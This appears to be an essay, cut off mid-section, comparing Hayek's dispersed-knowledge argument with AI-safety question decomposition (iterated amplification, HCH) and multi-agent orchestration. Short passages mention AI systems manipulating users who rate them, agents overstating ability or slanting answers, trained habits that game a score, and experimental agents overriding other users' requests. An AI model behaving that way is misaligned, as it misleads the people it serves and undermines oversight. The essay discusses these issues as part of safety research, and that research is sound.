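# Dispersed knowledge and market coordination compared with top-down question decomposition

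## Two ways to divide a hard question

Question decomposition is a way to answer questions too large for one person or AI model to answer well. Someone splits the question into smaller ones, gives each to a helper, and combines their answers. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, took up the method because it might let people get trustworthy answers from systems more capable than they are. A market also divides work, but nobody assigns the parts. People decide for themselves what to do, based on what things cost and what work pays.

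In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that no planning board could gather the knowledge an economy depends on, because that knowledge is dispersed, existing only in pieces held by different people. A crowd of AI helpers taking orders from one coordinator has the same structure, with the coordinator in the planning board's place. Here, *centre* means whoever divides the work and combines the results, whether a planning board or a coordinator.

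### How a question tree works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a city choosing between two public transit designs. The person at the top asks helpers which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The helper who gets the question about usefulness may find it too big and ask other helpers which riders each design serves badly, how many passengers it can carry, and how often it will break down. The helper working on capacity may split that question again, into present ridership and likely bottlenecks. Eventually, a helper gets a question small enough to answer directly.

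Each helper then combines the answers from below and passes a single answer up to whoever asked, until the person at the top has three answers to weigh. This structure is called a *question tree* because it branches like a tree when drawn. Weighing the answers takes more than arithmetic, since the person at the top has to decide how much extra risk a cheaper design is worth.

In *Factored Cognition* (2018), Andreas Stuhlmüller described a stricter version that he and his colleagues were working on at Ought, a non-profit. Each question gets its own workspace and its own helper, who has perhaps 15 minutes. The helper can answer, keep notes or ask subquestions, and has a budget to divide among the subquestions. Helpers can't see one another's workspaces, so all they know of the rest of the tree is the question they were given and the answers to their subquestions. They pass long documents as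 references, so a helper can receive a whole book and open only the relevant page.

The isolation is meant to make the reasoning easy to inspect, though it looks perverse and has a drawback. If no helper builds up a private understanding over hours of work, all the reasoning is in the written questions and answers, where another person can read it step by step. A bad conclusion could then arise only from a chain of steps that people had endorsed. Stuhlmüller called this far from a guarantee of good behaviour, but a much better starting point than training a system purely for success at its tasks, where nobody observes what goal its reasoning serves.

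### Iterated amplification, HCH and factored cognition

Christiano and colleagues proposed question trees for AI to address a training problem. To train a model, a developer needs a way to score its attempts. A program can do this in Go, and a person can do it for photograph labelling. Christiano and colleagues were worried about tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, where no single person can do the job or judge whether it has been done well. Developers tend to use a measurable stand-in for such judgments, such as user ratings, but a system that trains hard on ratings may learn to manipulate the users who give them. Researchers now call the general problem *scalable oversight*, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

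*Iterated amplification* is a training scheme that uses a question tree one level deep. A person receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help answer it. A copy of the current model answers the subquestion, and the person asks another. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person writes an answer to the original question. The developers then train the model to give, on its own, the answers that the person and the copies gave together. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) for the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. In this notation, the developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M).

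At first the model answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone. The model learns to copy the easy answers that the person can give unaided. The person can then answer somewhat harder questions by splitting them into subquestions for the model, which learns those answers too, and the process repeats. If every question were split into five subquestions, the tenth level of the tree would need almost ten million helpers. Iterated amplification never builds that tree, because each round adds only one level of splitting and the model, if it learns faithfully, gives the answers that the lower levels would have produced.

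In the 2018 experiments, a short program took the person's place, and the questions were small computational puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It consulted the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times for each kind of puzzle, while ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples. This is good evidence that a model can learn from splitting when somebody already knows how to split. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether people can break up interesting real questions, and the scheme depends on people being able to do so.

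HCH, a deliberately circular name short for "humans consulting HCH", is the ideal behind the scheme, with no limit on the number of helpers. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a person with a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answers the same person would give with access to the machine. The person is therefore consulting a copy, who can consult another copy, without end. Paul Christiano offered this as a precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement and did not suppose that anybody could build it. A commenter on the post, cousin_it, pointed out that because the definition is circular, more than one pattern of answers may satisfy it, and some may be weird. For instance, if every copy passes each question along and repeats whatever comes back, any answer is consistent with the definition. Cutting off the tree of copies at a fixed depth removes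 the ambiguity, because the people on the bottom level have to answer alone.

Both ideas rest on the hypothesis of *factored cognition*, which holds that many short, separate pieces of work, each with little context, can add up to hard thinking. Ought went on to test it with volunteers. In later comments, Stuhlmüller was careful to call it a research question and said that even a positive answer would not make it a method for making AI safe. But he thought that splitting tasks into steps people can understand might be a safer way to train powerful AI than *end-to-end* training, in which developers do not break the task into such steps, provided it could keep pace.

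AI developers now commonly build question trees. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, describe AI agents that delegate subtasks to copies of themselves, and call this the design behind frontier coding and research agents. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) presents a method for training one shared model to fill every position in such a tree. The result is a practical system similar to HCH, but without the human. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, had a team of 1,000 agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They instructed one lead agent to split the problem into parts and assign them to the other 999.

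Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several business deployments a single agent frequently did better work than a coordinator with subagents, often more cheaply, though the company still recommends subagents for parallel work and verification. The engineers who build these systems split work mainly to get more of it done, whereas the 2018 proposals aimed more to produce steps that a person could check.

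### Work that nobody assigns

Taking away the centre's power to assign tasks does not by itself create a market. Anthropic had already proved Fermat's theorem before the 1,000-agent run, using a few dozen agents directed by a researcher. Martin and colleagues report that any of those agents could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. The agents had considerable freedom, but there were no prices. The website Left to Solve is closer to a market. It lists 57,410 open mathematical problems, the owners of AI agents choose which to attempt, and a proof checker verifies the solutions. Some problems carry prizes, which act as prices by giving owners a reason to pick one problem over another.

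Prices do two jobs that are easy to run together: they direct effort, and they state beliefs.

When tin becomes more expensive, manufacturers use less of it. Hayek stressed that they don't need to know whether a source of supply has failed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. The price signals how scarce or valuable tin has become, but not why. A fee for a task or a bounty on a problem influences people in the same way and, like the price of tin, is not a prediction that events could prove wrong.

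In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay according to an outcome. If a contract pays $1 should a certain supplier miss a delivery this year, and it trades at 20 cents, traders are putting the chance at roughly 20 per cent. One of the variants of HCH that Christiano sketched replaces the question-answering machine with a market's prediction of what the person would say. Markets can therefore be used inside question trees, but a prediction market only estimates the answer to a question that somebody has already posed.

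### An invented example: the fluid bags

Suppose that a hospital network with twenty wards buys 200,000 bags of intravenous fluid a year, 10,000 for each ward. A new supplier offers bags for 40 cents less each, and the managers use a question tree to decide whether to switch. The person at the top asks how much the network would save, whether the new supplier is as reliable as the old one, and whether the new fluid is clinically equivalent. The network would save $80,000 a year, and the answer to the other two questions is yes. Together, these answers support switching.

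A pharmacist on one ward knows that the new bags do not fit that ward's pumps. To use the bags, the ward would have to hire other pumps, which would cost $90,000 a year. No subquestion covers pumps, so the managers never learn of the problem. Every helper has answered correctly, but the network is about to lose $10,000 a year. Lyu and colleagues face the same difficulty in training agents, because a reward for solving subtasks does not show whether those were the right subtasks to create. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports that models frequently recover from a wrong first split, but that the first split still matters to their overall performance.

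Now suppose each ward buys its bags from its own budget and names the discount at which it would take a new bag instead of an old one. For nineteen wards the bags are interchangeable, so any discount will do. In the twentieth, the pharmacist divides $90,000 by 10,000 bags and asks for $9 a bag. The supplier is offering 40 cents, so nineteen wards switch, one does not, and the network saves $76,000. The pump problem affected the decision even though nobody asked about pumps and nobody outside the ward learned that they were the trouble. The wards also arrived at a split order, which the managers' yes-or-no question had left out.

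A prediction market would help less directly here. The price of a contract on missed deliveries has nothing to do with pumps. A contract on whether a network-wide change has saved money after a year would work better, since the pharmacist could profit by betting against it. But someone would still have to think of writing that contract, and the managers would have to guess why its price was low.

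An example like this one is easy to rig, and a defender of question trees has fair replies. The managers could have added a catch-all question, like the one about risks and possible problems in Christiano and colleagues' transit tree, and a helper who took it seriously might have phoned the wards. The version with prices also depends on conditions built into the example. The ward pays for its own bags, so it gives up 40 cents a bag if it exaggerates a minor inconvenience to avoid the change, and the pharmacist knows what other pumps cost. A price without reasons can also hide a cheap remedy. If another ward had suitable pumps sitting idle, the managers could have solved the problem for almost nothing, but not if all they saw was "$9" with no mention of pumps.

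It is harder to tell whether Hayek's argument counts against a question tree when the helpers are AI agents working towards one goal. Hayek had in mind people who know different things and also want different things. Christiano and colleagues counted it an advantage of their scheme that copies of a model, unlike the members of a human organisation, bring no politics or conflicting preferences to manage. If Hayek's argument does still apply, it is also unclear whether prices among those agents could put to use the knowledge that the tree leaves out.

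## Hayek's case that the centre cannot gather the knowledge

Hayek's 1945 essay came twenty-five years into the socialist calculation debate, in which economists disagreed over whether a government that owned every mine and factory could work out how to use them well. The sceptics gave several reasons why it could not, and only some of those reasons are relevant to question trees.

### Planning without prices

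The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that citizens of a socialist state could trade consumer goods. A beer drinker could swap a ration of soft drinks for more beer, and people might use money for such trades. But the state would own all the blast furnaces, so nobody would buy or sell them, and a thing that nobody exchanges has no price.

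Mises thought central planning could not work without prices. Planners can see without arithmetic that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800. They would find it much harder to decide whether to dam a river for electricity, extend a coal mine or find a better use for the coal, because each project uses a different mixture of materials, labour and time, and without prices they have no common unit in which to add these up. A farmer living alone can choose between grazing and hunting without prices, but only because producing food either way takes so few steps.

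Mises argued mainly that a planner who knew every physical fact about the economy would still have no common unit for comparing costs. This is very different from arguing that the planner could never learn the facts, although Mises did also remark that no single mind could master all the possibilities of production.

### A board that sets prices by trial and error

The socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner agreed that planners need prices but denied that they need a market in factories to get them. Lange (1936) proposed in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* that a planning board announce the prices of materials and machinery. The board could start with any prices, then raise a price whenever demand exceeded supply and lower it whenever supply exceeded demand, until the two matched. Households would choose their purchases freely. Managers of state enterprises would treat the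 board's prices as fixed, produce as cheaply as they could, and expand until their *marginal cost*, the cost of making one more unit, equalled the price. Lange thanked Mises for making socialists face the problem.

Lerner (1937), in *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics*, defended the same rule for managers on simpler grounds. Society should make another unit of something only if people value it more than what they give up to get it, and a manager who equates price with marginal cost follows this principle. Lerner rejected schemes in which officials solve every equation before anybody acts, and wrote that in a practical administration an officer should have "only a manageable number of things to consider". The helpers in Stuhlmüller's version of a question tree have a similarly limited task, with 15 minutes and a single question each.

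In Lange and Lerner's proposal, managers keep what they know about their own factories, and the board watches for shortages and surpluses. The board does not try to know everything, so the objection that it cannot does not refute their proposal.

Lange had designed the procedure to avoid a difficulty Hayek raised in 1935. In principle, the right prices are the solution to a set of simultaneous equations. Hayek estimated that there would be at least hundreds of thousands of equations, and thought nobody could solve them in a lifetime with the methods of the day. Computers have since weakened this objection. Looking back on his scheme almost thirty years later, Lange dismissed it, saying that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. He conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and that a planner would have to rely on the market for these.

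Hayek's 1940 reply to trial and error, reprinted with the 1935 essay in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948), has lasted better. He argued that the board's prices would come late and would lump different things together. A market price changes as soon as traders know that conditions have changed, but the board has to wait for reports, check them, clear up contradictions and notify every manager. It also can't set a separate price for every batch of goods in every place, so it sets one for each class of goods. A manager then has no reason to look for a local bargain, and no way to pay extra to end a sudden local shortage. Hayek compared the scheme to an army in which soldiers may move only on special command, and only the exact distance headquarters orders.

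Trial-and-error pricing does not work at all for some goods made to order. Firms that build ships and heavy machinery rarely make the same thing twice in a short time, and they face different rivals for each contract. The board cannot set a price by watching supply and demand for a ship that one customer wants once. It would have to go through the calculations of every possible builder and buyer. Most questions in a question tree are closer to these one-off orders than to a standard good such as tin, so a centre that tried to set fees for them by trial and error would get few trials.

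Hayek also asked what would happen to somebody outside an industry who knew a cheaper method. In a market, that person can undercut the established firms and prove the method is cheaper by staying in business. Under the board, which fixes the price, the newcomer has to persuade officials before trying the method, so the board again has to judge how factories should run.

Hayek admitted that how much all this would cost was "a matter of practical judgment", and he offered no measurements. Delay now looks like the weaker objection, because software could collect reports and send out new prices in seconds, but a newcomer would still have to convince an official first.

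### The argument of 1945

In his 1945 essay, Hayek argued that no single mind ever has all the relevant information, a settled ranking of aims and complete knowledge of the available means. Someone who did could find the best plan by logic, and economists had already worked out the conditions it must satisfy. Proving that the facts would determine the best plan if one person knew them all is therefore not enough. Economists have to show how people who each know part of the facts can arrive at a good plan.

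Scientific knowledge is fairly easy to bring together because it consists of general rules, which anybody can look up or learn from an expert. Hayek was more interested in "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", or *local knowledge* for short. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent's knowledge is almost entirely of temporary opportunities. Others know of an idle machine, or of surplus stock that a firm could use during an interruption in supplies. Hayek thought such knowledge was just as useful to society as knowledge of a better technique, and complained that people tended to look down on those who profited from it.

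Local knowledge matters because circumstances change. If they didn't, a board could spend years collecting facts and then follow the resulting plan for decades. Hayek thought many planners underestimated this change and assumed that running a factory is more or less mechanical once it is built. He cited business experience, in which two managers with the same equipment can have very different costs, and keeping costs from rising is a constant struggle. Goods keep flowing because one supplier steps in at once when another fails to deliver, and because a plant can buy roof tiles or stationery on the day it needs them. National totals look steady only because people keep making these adjustments.

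Much of what researchers have given to question trees does not change in this way. A theorem stays the same while the helpers work on it, and so does the distance between two points in a network. Hayek's argument has much less force against a tree working on such questions than against one running a hospital's supplies.

The board could not rely on statistics to keep up with events, because compiling them means counting things as the same even when they differ in location, quality or some other respect that may matter. A count of 400 lathes in a district does not show that one of them stands idle next door to the factory that needs it. Hayek concluded that the centre would have to leave decisions that depend on such details to the "man on the spot".

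That person, though, knows little about the rest of the economy, and almost any event in the world might affect what a factory manager ought to do today. Hayek answered that the manager need not hear about these events, because prices, as with tin, show how scarce each thing has become. He added that even a single mind running a small, self-contained economy would likewise attach a number to each scarce resource and consult those numbers, because nobody could rethink the whole plan at every small change.

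### A tin shortage in numbers

Hayek gave no figures in his tin example, so suppose that three firms together use 100 tonnes a year, at $20,000 a tonne. A pewter maker uses 20 tonnes and would switch to another metal if tin cost more than $23,000 a tonne. A cannery uses 50 tonnes and would switch at $30,000. A solder maker uses 30 tonnes and would not switch until the price reached $60,000.

Now a mine floods, and only 80 tonnes are available. At the old price the firms still want 100, so they bid against one another until the price passes $23,000 and the pewter maker drops out. The other two want exactly 80 tonnes, so the price settles below $30,000, say at $24,000.

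Suppose instead that no mine has flooded, but a new battery maker wants 20 tonnes and will pay up to $40,000 a tonne. The price again climbs past $23,000, the pewter maker again switches to another metal, and the other three firms share the 100 tonnes. The pewter maker does the right thing in both cases without knowing which has occurred. If the substitute is zinc, its price rises too, and roofers start using less of it without having heard of the mine or the batteries.

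A board that knew about the flood but not about the substitutes might cut every firm's tin by a fifth. Each tonne a firm loses costs it the price at which it would switch to another metal, so the cut costs the three firms $752,000 in total. Under the market price, the firm that can most easily spare the tin gives up all 20 tonnes, at a cost of $460,000.

With three firms, the board could do equally well by telephoning each one, provided it could trust their answers. But a firm that gets its tin free has good reason to exaggerate its need. Hayek also had in mind tens of thousands of users, whose alternatives keep changing. Economists have since proved that prices economise on communication, but only under stated conditions.

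In *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*, Bowles describes Hayek's price as both a message about scarcity and a motivation to act on it. A pewter maker that ignored the price rise would lose $1,000 on every tonne. The answers in a question tree give helpers no such motive, but helpers who already want what the asker wants may not need one.

Hayek went too far when he wrote that the causes of a shortage are of no interest to the user beyond their effects on the user's own surroundings. He had himself observed in 1940 that almost every decision about how to produce depends partly on what people expect to happen. A pewter maker who must buy new moulds to use zinc wants to know whether the tin mine will reopen in a month, and cannot learn that from today's tin price of $24,000. A market in tin for delivery next year would help, if enough people who knew about the mine traded in it.

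### What Hayek conceded

Hayek granted that a body of suitably chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge. He added that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the experts, and that scientific knowledge is a small part of the problem. The second point may hold for running an economy, but scientific knowledge is a large part of what researchers hope to get from question trees. For a question about protein chemistry or number theory, his concession therefore undermines most of his case that a centre cannot gather the knowledge it needs.

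Hayek also granted that adjustment through prices is probably never perfect, and that it works less well when prices are slow to move. He was impressed that so many people "move in the right direction" when perhaps only a handful of them know the cause. He thought people had stumbled on the price system rather than designed it, and had not yet learned to make the best use of it. He claimed that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain features of the existing system, particularly people's freedom to choose their work and so to use their own knowledge and skill. This claim covered only what had been designed by 1945, and a better design could overturn it.

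### Knowledge that people cannot report

The shipper could tell a planning board about the half-empty steamers, if the board asked in time. Other knowledge is harder to pass on. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the term *tacit knowledge* for what people can use but cannot fully put into words. In *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, the economist Lynne Kiesling discusses the standard example of cyclists, most of whom could not explain the physics that keeps a bicycle upright. Hayek had made a similar point in 1935, when he wrote that much of what engineers know is "a technique of thought" that lets them find new solutions quickly when circumstances change. A board could not collect those solutions in advance, because they do not exist yet.

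Kiesling adds that people often do not know their own preferences until they face a choice. She would probably have no answer if someone asked her, with no purchase in view, what she would pay for a can of sparkling water. She would have one at an airport shop with a free water fountain beside it, and perhaps a different one after walking five miles on a hot day. Likewise, the pharmacist in the hospital example had no reason to work out the $9 a bag until somebody offered a discount.

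In a 1968 lecture, which appeared in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek took this further. He thought that competition has to reveal which goods are scarce, and even which things count as goods, whereas economists usually start from a given stock of scarce goods. On this account, the market creates some of the knowledge that it uses. Competition is worth its considerable cost only because nobody knows the result beforehand, just as nobody would hold a race knowing who was going to win. People look for opportunities where prices suggest that the search will pay. They rely largely on an ability to notice things, and they could not describe this ability in detail or report it to a government agency.

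Questions can also prompt discoveries. If the managers had asked the wards what discount they would need, the pharmacist would have done the same calculation. And people can often answer well from tacit knowledge. For example, an experienced mechanic can say that an engine is about to fail without being able to say why. An ordinary adviser who trusts the mechanic can use that answer without an explanation. The missing explanation is a bigger problem for Stuhlmüller's question tree, because its whole purpose is to put the reasoning in writing so that another person can check it.

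The evidence that markets discover facts is thin, and Hayek explained why it has to be. Where competition is worth having, no observer knows all the facts it could have uncovered, so nobody can count the ones it missed. One can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that don't, and he thought the historical record emphatically favoured competition. AI helpers have no such record, but they are easy to experiment on. A researcher can give a fact to one helper and count how often a question tree finds it, and how often a market does. Hayek accepted that such a test was possible in principle but expected the result to be of little interest. It would be of great interest, though, to anyone comparing these two ways of organising AI helpers.

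### The argument against question trees

Hayek was writing about economies and never discussed a procedure for answering questions. A critic who wants to turn his case against question trees needs something like this:

1. Helpers know things that bear on the question and that the asker does not know.
2. The asker cannot frame questions that would draw all of those things out.
3. Some of this knowledge is useful only if the helper who holds it makes the decision.
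4. A market among the helpers would put the knowledge to use.

If all four hold, a question tree wastes knowledge that a market would use. The critic needs only three of them, because a tree loses knowledge if either the asker cannot find the right questions or the right answers are useful only to the helper.

Hayek starts from the premise that human helpers know things the asker does not. Applying that premise to AI helpers extends his argument. In HCH, every helper is a copy of the same person, so they all begin with the same knowledge. They come to know different things only as they work, when one opens a page that the asker never reads or spends an hour on one file of a large program. This knowledge is dispersed, but there is less of it than a pharmacist gains in ten years on a ward, and the centre helped distribute it.

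Hayek never claimed that a planning board would fail because it didn't know the right questions to ask, though his remarks on statistics come closest to saying so. A subquestion, like a column heading on a statistical form, determines in advance what kind of answer will count. But a helper who answers in sentences, unlike someone who can only enter a figure in a column, can add that the question misses the point.

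Gogoll (2026) gives the critic a better example in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, which applies Hayek's argument to companies that write software. A developer knows that one part of a system keeps data for 72 hours after deletion, but sees this as a technical compromise and never considers that it might concern users' privacy. Suppose a manager who does care about privacy asks whether the delete button works. The developer can honestly say yes without mentioning the 72 hours. This illustration doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but the problem doesn't depend on selfishness, so it could arise just as well among AI helpers that all want to be useful.

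Hayek's 1945 essay is less strict than people tend to remember about whether the person who holds the knowledge must also make the decision. He wrote that others can benefit from a person's local knowledge only if the decisions that depend on it "are left to him or are made with his active coöperation". A defender of question trees can cite the second option, since a tree is a way of organising cooperation. Hayek's 1968 lecture is stricter, claiming that only the knowledge of an organisation's managers can have an effect within it. Taken literally, that is false, because managers can ask their staff.

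Still, a helper in a tree may choose how to split its question and spend its budget, but it cannot act on what it finds or drop the question for a better one. How much this matters depends on how long the knowledge stays useful. If the steamer sails tonight, the shipper's news will be worthless by the time it has gone up the tree and an order has come back down. The pharmacist's pumps will still be the wrong ones next week, so anybody who hears about them can use the information. The premise is therefore sound for fleeting opportunities and for skills that people can show only in practice. It is much weaker for facts that somebody can write down and send, and some writers now argue that AI is making it possible to write down and send a great deal more knowledge.

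The claim that a market would do better is the largest of the four extensions. Hayek made it about economies with private property and competing firms, which Gogoll counts among the conditions of the argument. Gogoll also points out that nothing like the price system exists for knowledge of ethical risks. Developers who bid for work on price and speed would have no more reason than before to mention the 72 hours. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek credited markets with two advantages over organisations. They can use what everybody knows, and they let people pursue different aims. The second advantage doesn't apply to a question tree, because the tree has a single question at the top.

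In his reply to Lange, Hayek also objected that Lange's managers were to compete with one another although they owned nothing and could not bear a loss. He thought it "pure illusion" to expect full competition unless the people who make the decisions pay for their mistakes. An AI agent that bids for a subtask usually owns nothing either. By Hayek's standard, anyone who sets up a market among such agents must first find a way to make them bear losses.

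## The case for assigning tasks from the top

Most employees own no part of the firm they work for and rarely bear the losses from their mistakes, yet firms get an enormous amount done. People inside a firm mostly do what a manager asks rather than trade with one another. Anyone who thinks prices coordinate work best has to explain why firms do so much work without them.

### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase observed that a worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders it, not because prices have changed. He argued that firms work this way because using a market is costly. People have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for every exchange. An employment contract replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits in return for a wage.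 The employer can settle the details later, which helps when nobody yet knows what the work will be.

Suppose a publisher needs 200 small drawings a month. If agreeing terms for each one takes the publisher and the artist 15 minutes, and their time is worth $40 an hour each, the negotiations cost $4,000 a month. If the publisher employs the artist and spends three minutes explaining each drawing, the explanations cost $800. The publisher could then waste up to $3,200 a month by giving the artist the wrong jobs before the market became the cheaper choice. Hayek's argument explains why an employer would lose money this way, but the employer might still be better off, as Coase argued.

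Coase expected managers to make worse use of resources as a firm grew, so he did not conclude that one firm should run everything. He thought a firm would stop growing once organising one more transaction inside it cost as much as buying from outside. By this reasoning, giving orders should suit small, frequent jobs whose details emerge late, which describes most subquestions fairly well. But software can also negotiate in milliseconds, which lowers the cost of using a market. Coase noticed a similar ambiguity with the telephone. It would make firms larger by helping managers direct distant workers, but most inventions also change the cost of using markets. A builder of AI teams can use his theory to identify which two costs to compare, but not to determine which is lower.

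Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, thought that his colleagues underrated how much economic activity takes place inside firms. In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), he imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would report large green areas joined by red lines, rather than a red network dotted with green. Simon suggested that "organizational economy" was a better name than "market economy".

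Orders explain only part of how these organisations work. Simon pointed out that an instruction often states just a result or a principle and leaves the employee to work out the rest. Pay also explains only part of it, because managers can rarely measure what each person contributed. Simon gave much of the credit to loyalty. People come to identify with an organisation, adopt its goals, and do more than anyone could force them to do. Railways depend on this extra effort, so a union can cripple one just by having its members follow every rule and do nothing more.

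A defender of Hayek can reply that the businesses in Simon's picture buy and sell at market prices, and go bankrupt if they plan badly enough. Mises's planners had neither market prices nor the threat of bankruptcy to guide them, so Simon's picture provides little evidence about whether a government can plan an economy. But a question tree is closer in size to a company, and the people running it can also look up outside prices, such as the cost of hiring a pump.

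Simon's point about loyalty is a stronger argument for assigning tasks from the top. Developers try to train models to pursue the user's goals, and to the extent that they succeed, the helpers are loyal from the start. Loyal staff also volunteer information. A pharmacist who cared about the whole hospital network might have called the managers about the pumps before anyone asked. Stuhlmüller's strict version of the tree loses much of this advantage because its isolated helpers have little chance to show initiative.

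### What a tree offers for safety

AI safety researchers have their own reasons to prefer a tree, mainly that a person can inspect it. Unlike a price of $9 a bag, an answer in a tree comes with the subquestions and answers that produced it. If every question is split into five, a reviewer who distrusts the top answer can read the five answers beneath it, pick the most doubtful and repeat the process from there. The reviewer needs to read only 50 answers to reach the tenth level, which has millions of helpers. This works only if the error shows in the answers, and the hospital's tree has no answer about pumps for the reviewer to doubt.

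Much current software offers less than this. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) complain that most systems show people only a final answer or, at best, a rough plan, so a user who spots a mistake cannot tell where it arose. Their prototype displays the whole plan as a diagram. A user can open any subtask, read what the agent did, change the instructions, or have the planner redo only a selected region. They tested it with 13 volunteers from an industrial research laboratory, who all used language models at least daily and rated their trust in the models' answers at 3.62 out of 7 on average. People like these are in the habit of checking, and it is less clear that a busy manager would inspect the subtasks.

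The second attraction of assigning tasks from the top is that helpers don't need a stake in the outcome. Hayek wanted decision-makers to bear losses because he expected them to be careless otherwise. A safety researcher is more likely to see a stake as a hazard, because an agent that profits from winning a task has a reason to overstate its ability, and one that profits from a particular answer has a reason to slant its work toward that answer. Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, has argued that large organisations are costly to run partly because their members' interests conflict, whereas copies of one AI need not have conflicting interests. Building helpers without a stake is still only an aim, since training can leave a model with habits that raised its score but don't help the asker.

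Some experiments suggest that separate loyalties do cause trouble among AI agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four simulated settings in which several users shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as the teams grew, and some overrode other people's requests. Appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. For the food orders, requiring agents to read their messages before placing an order worked well. These results are evidence against relying on agents that serve different users to coordinate by talking, but not against using prices to coordinate them.

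The third attraction is cheap labour. Hayek's planning board had to rely on statistics partly because it could not send somebody to look at every lathe. HCH has no limit on helpers, so in theory it could assign one to each lathe and another to each question about that lathe. Suppose that asking a question costs ten cents of computing and the hospital managers put 500 questions to each of the twenty wards. The 10,000 questions would cost $1,000, far less than a saving of $80,000, and one of them might well concern pumps. But where the helpers cannot look up the facts themselves, the staff have to answer, and at a minute per question, all 10,000 would take them 167 hours.

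### How an orchestrating model runs a team

Engineers call a model that acts as the centre an *orchestrator*. In the usual arrangement, as He and colleagues describe it, the orchestrator reads the user's request and writes a plan, often as a graph. Each box is a subtask for a named agent, and each arrow carries one subtask's output to the next. The agents do nothing until the orchestrator calls them.

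Suppose a user asks whether rents in Leeds have risen faster than wages. The orchestrator might send one agent to find the rents and another to find the wages at the same time, because neither search depends on the other. It would pass both sets of figures to an agent that does arithmetic, then write the answer from the result. If the wage figures turn out to cover all of Yorkshire, the user can trace the mistake to the wage search.

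He and colleagues list three advantages over letting agents organise themselves: everyone can see where data goes, agents spend less effort communicating, and one plan covers the whole job. If 1,000 helpers might each need to talk to any other, there are 499,500 possible pairs, but if they all report to a centre there are only 1,000 connections. A single plan also stops two agents from using different definitions of rent. Current models seem to suit this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with a defined input and output, but struggle when they have long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy.

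Some of these advantages don't require a central planner to assign tasks. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, object that central planning is only as good as the central model, and that sending every observation to the centre requires too much communication as a team grows. In their system, each simulated robot arm chooses its own action and reports it, along with any claim on shared space. The arms still need a centre to prevent collisions, but this is a simple program with fixed rules that stops actions that would clash. The arms succeeded about as often as with conventional methods, and on one sorting task they used less than a seventieth of the communication needed when the arms conversed with each other.

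### When a coordinator helped and when it hurt

The most systematic comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In *independent* teams, agents worked alone and a final step pooled their results. In *decentralised* teams, agents exchanged messages as peers. In *centralised* teams, they communicated through an orchestrator. *Hybrid* teams had an orchestrator and also let agents talk to one another. All the designs had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so a team could not score higher merely by doing more work.

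Centralised teams did best at financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, scoring 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. Decentralised teams did best at browsing the web for hard-to-find information, where it helps to look in many places at once, but their gain was only 9.2 per cent. At planning in a game, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did between 39 and 70 per cent worse than the single agent, and independent agents did worst.

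Kim and colleagues explain the losses in a way that Hayek would have recognised. A single agent keeps everything it has learned in one memory, while members of a team have to compress what they know into messages, which loses detail. Under a fixed budget, the messages also use up effort that could have gone into the task. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the problems. This fits Anthropic's experience that one agent often beats a coordinator with subagents.

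The best evidence for central coordination concerns errors. By Kim and colleagues' measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, because an orchestrator could catch some errors before combining the results. Their statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in scores, though it picked the best design for 87 per cent of held-out test cases.

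Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about Hayek's argument. None of the teams used prices, so the decentralised ones coordinated by talking, as colleagues do, rather than through a market. Kim and colleagues also held the computing budget fixed, whereas the theoretical case for trees relies on abundant labour. A tree that loses to a single agent on an equal budget might still win with a hundred times the agent's budget.

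### Who divided up Fermat's Last Theorem

Two mathematical projects of 2026 used far more labour than that. Each *formalised* a proof that mathematicians already accepted, that is, rewrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

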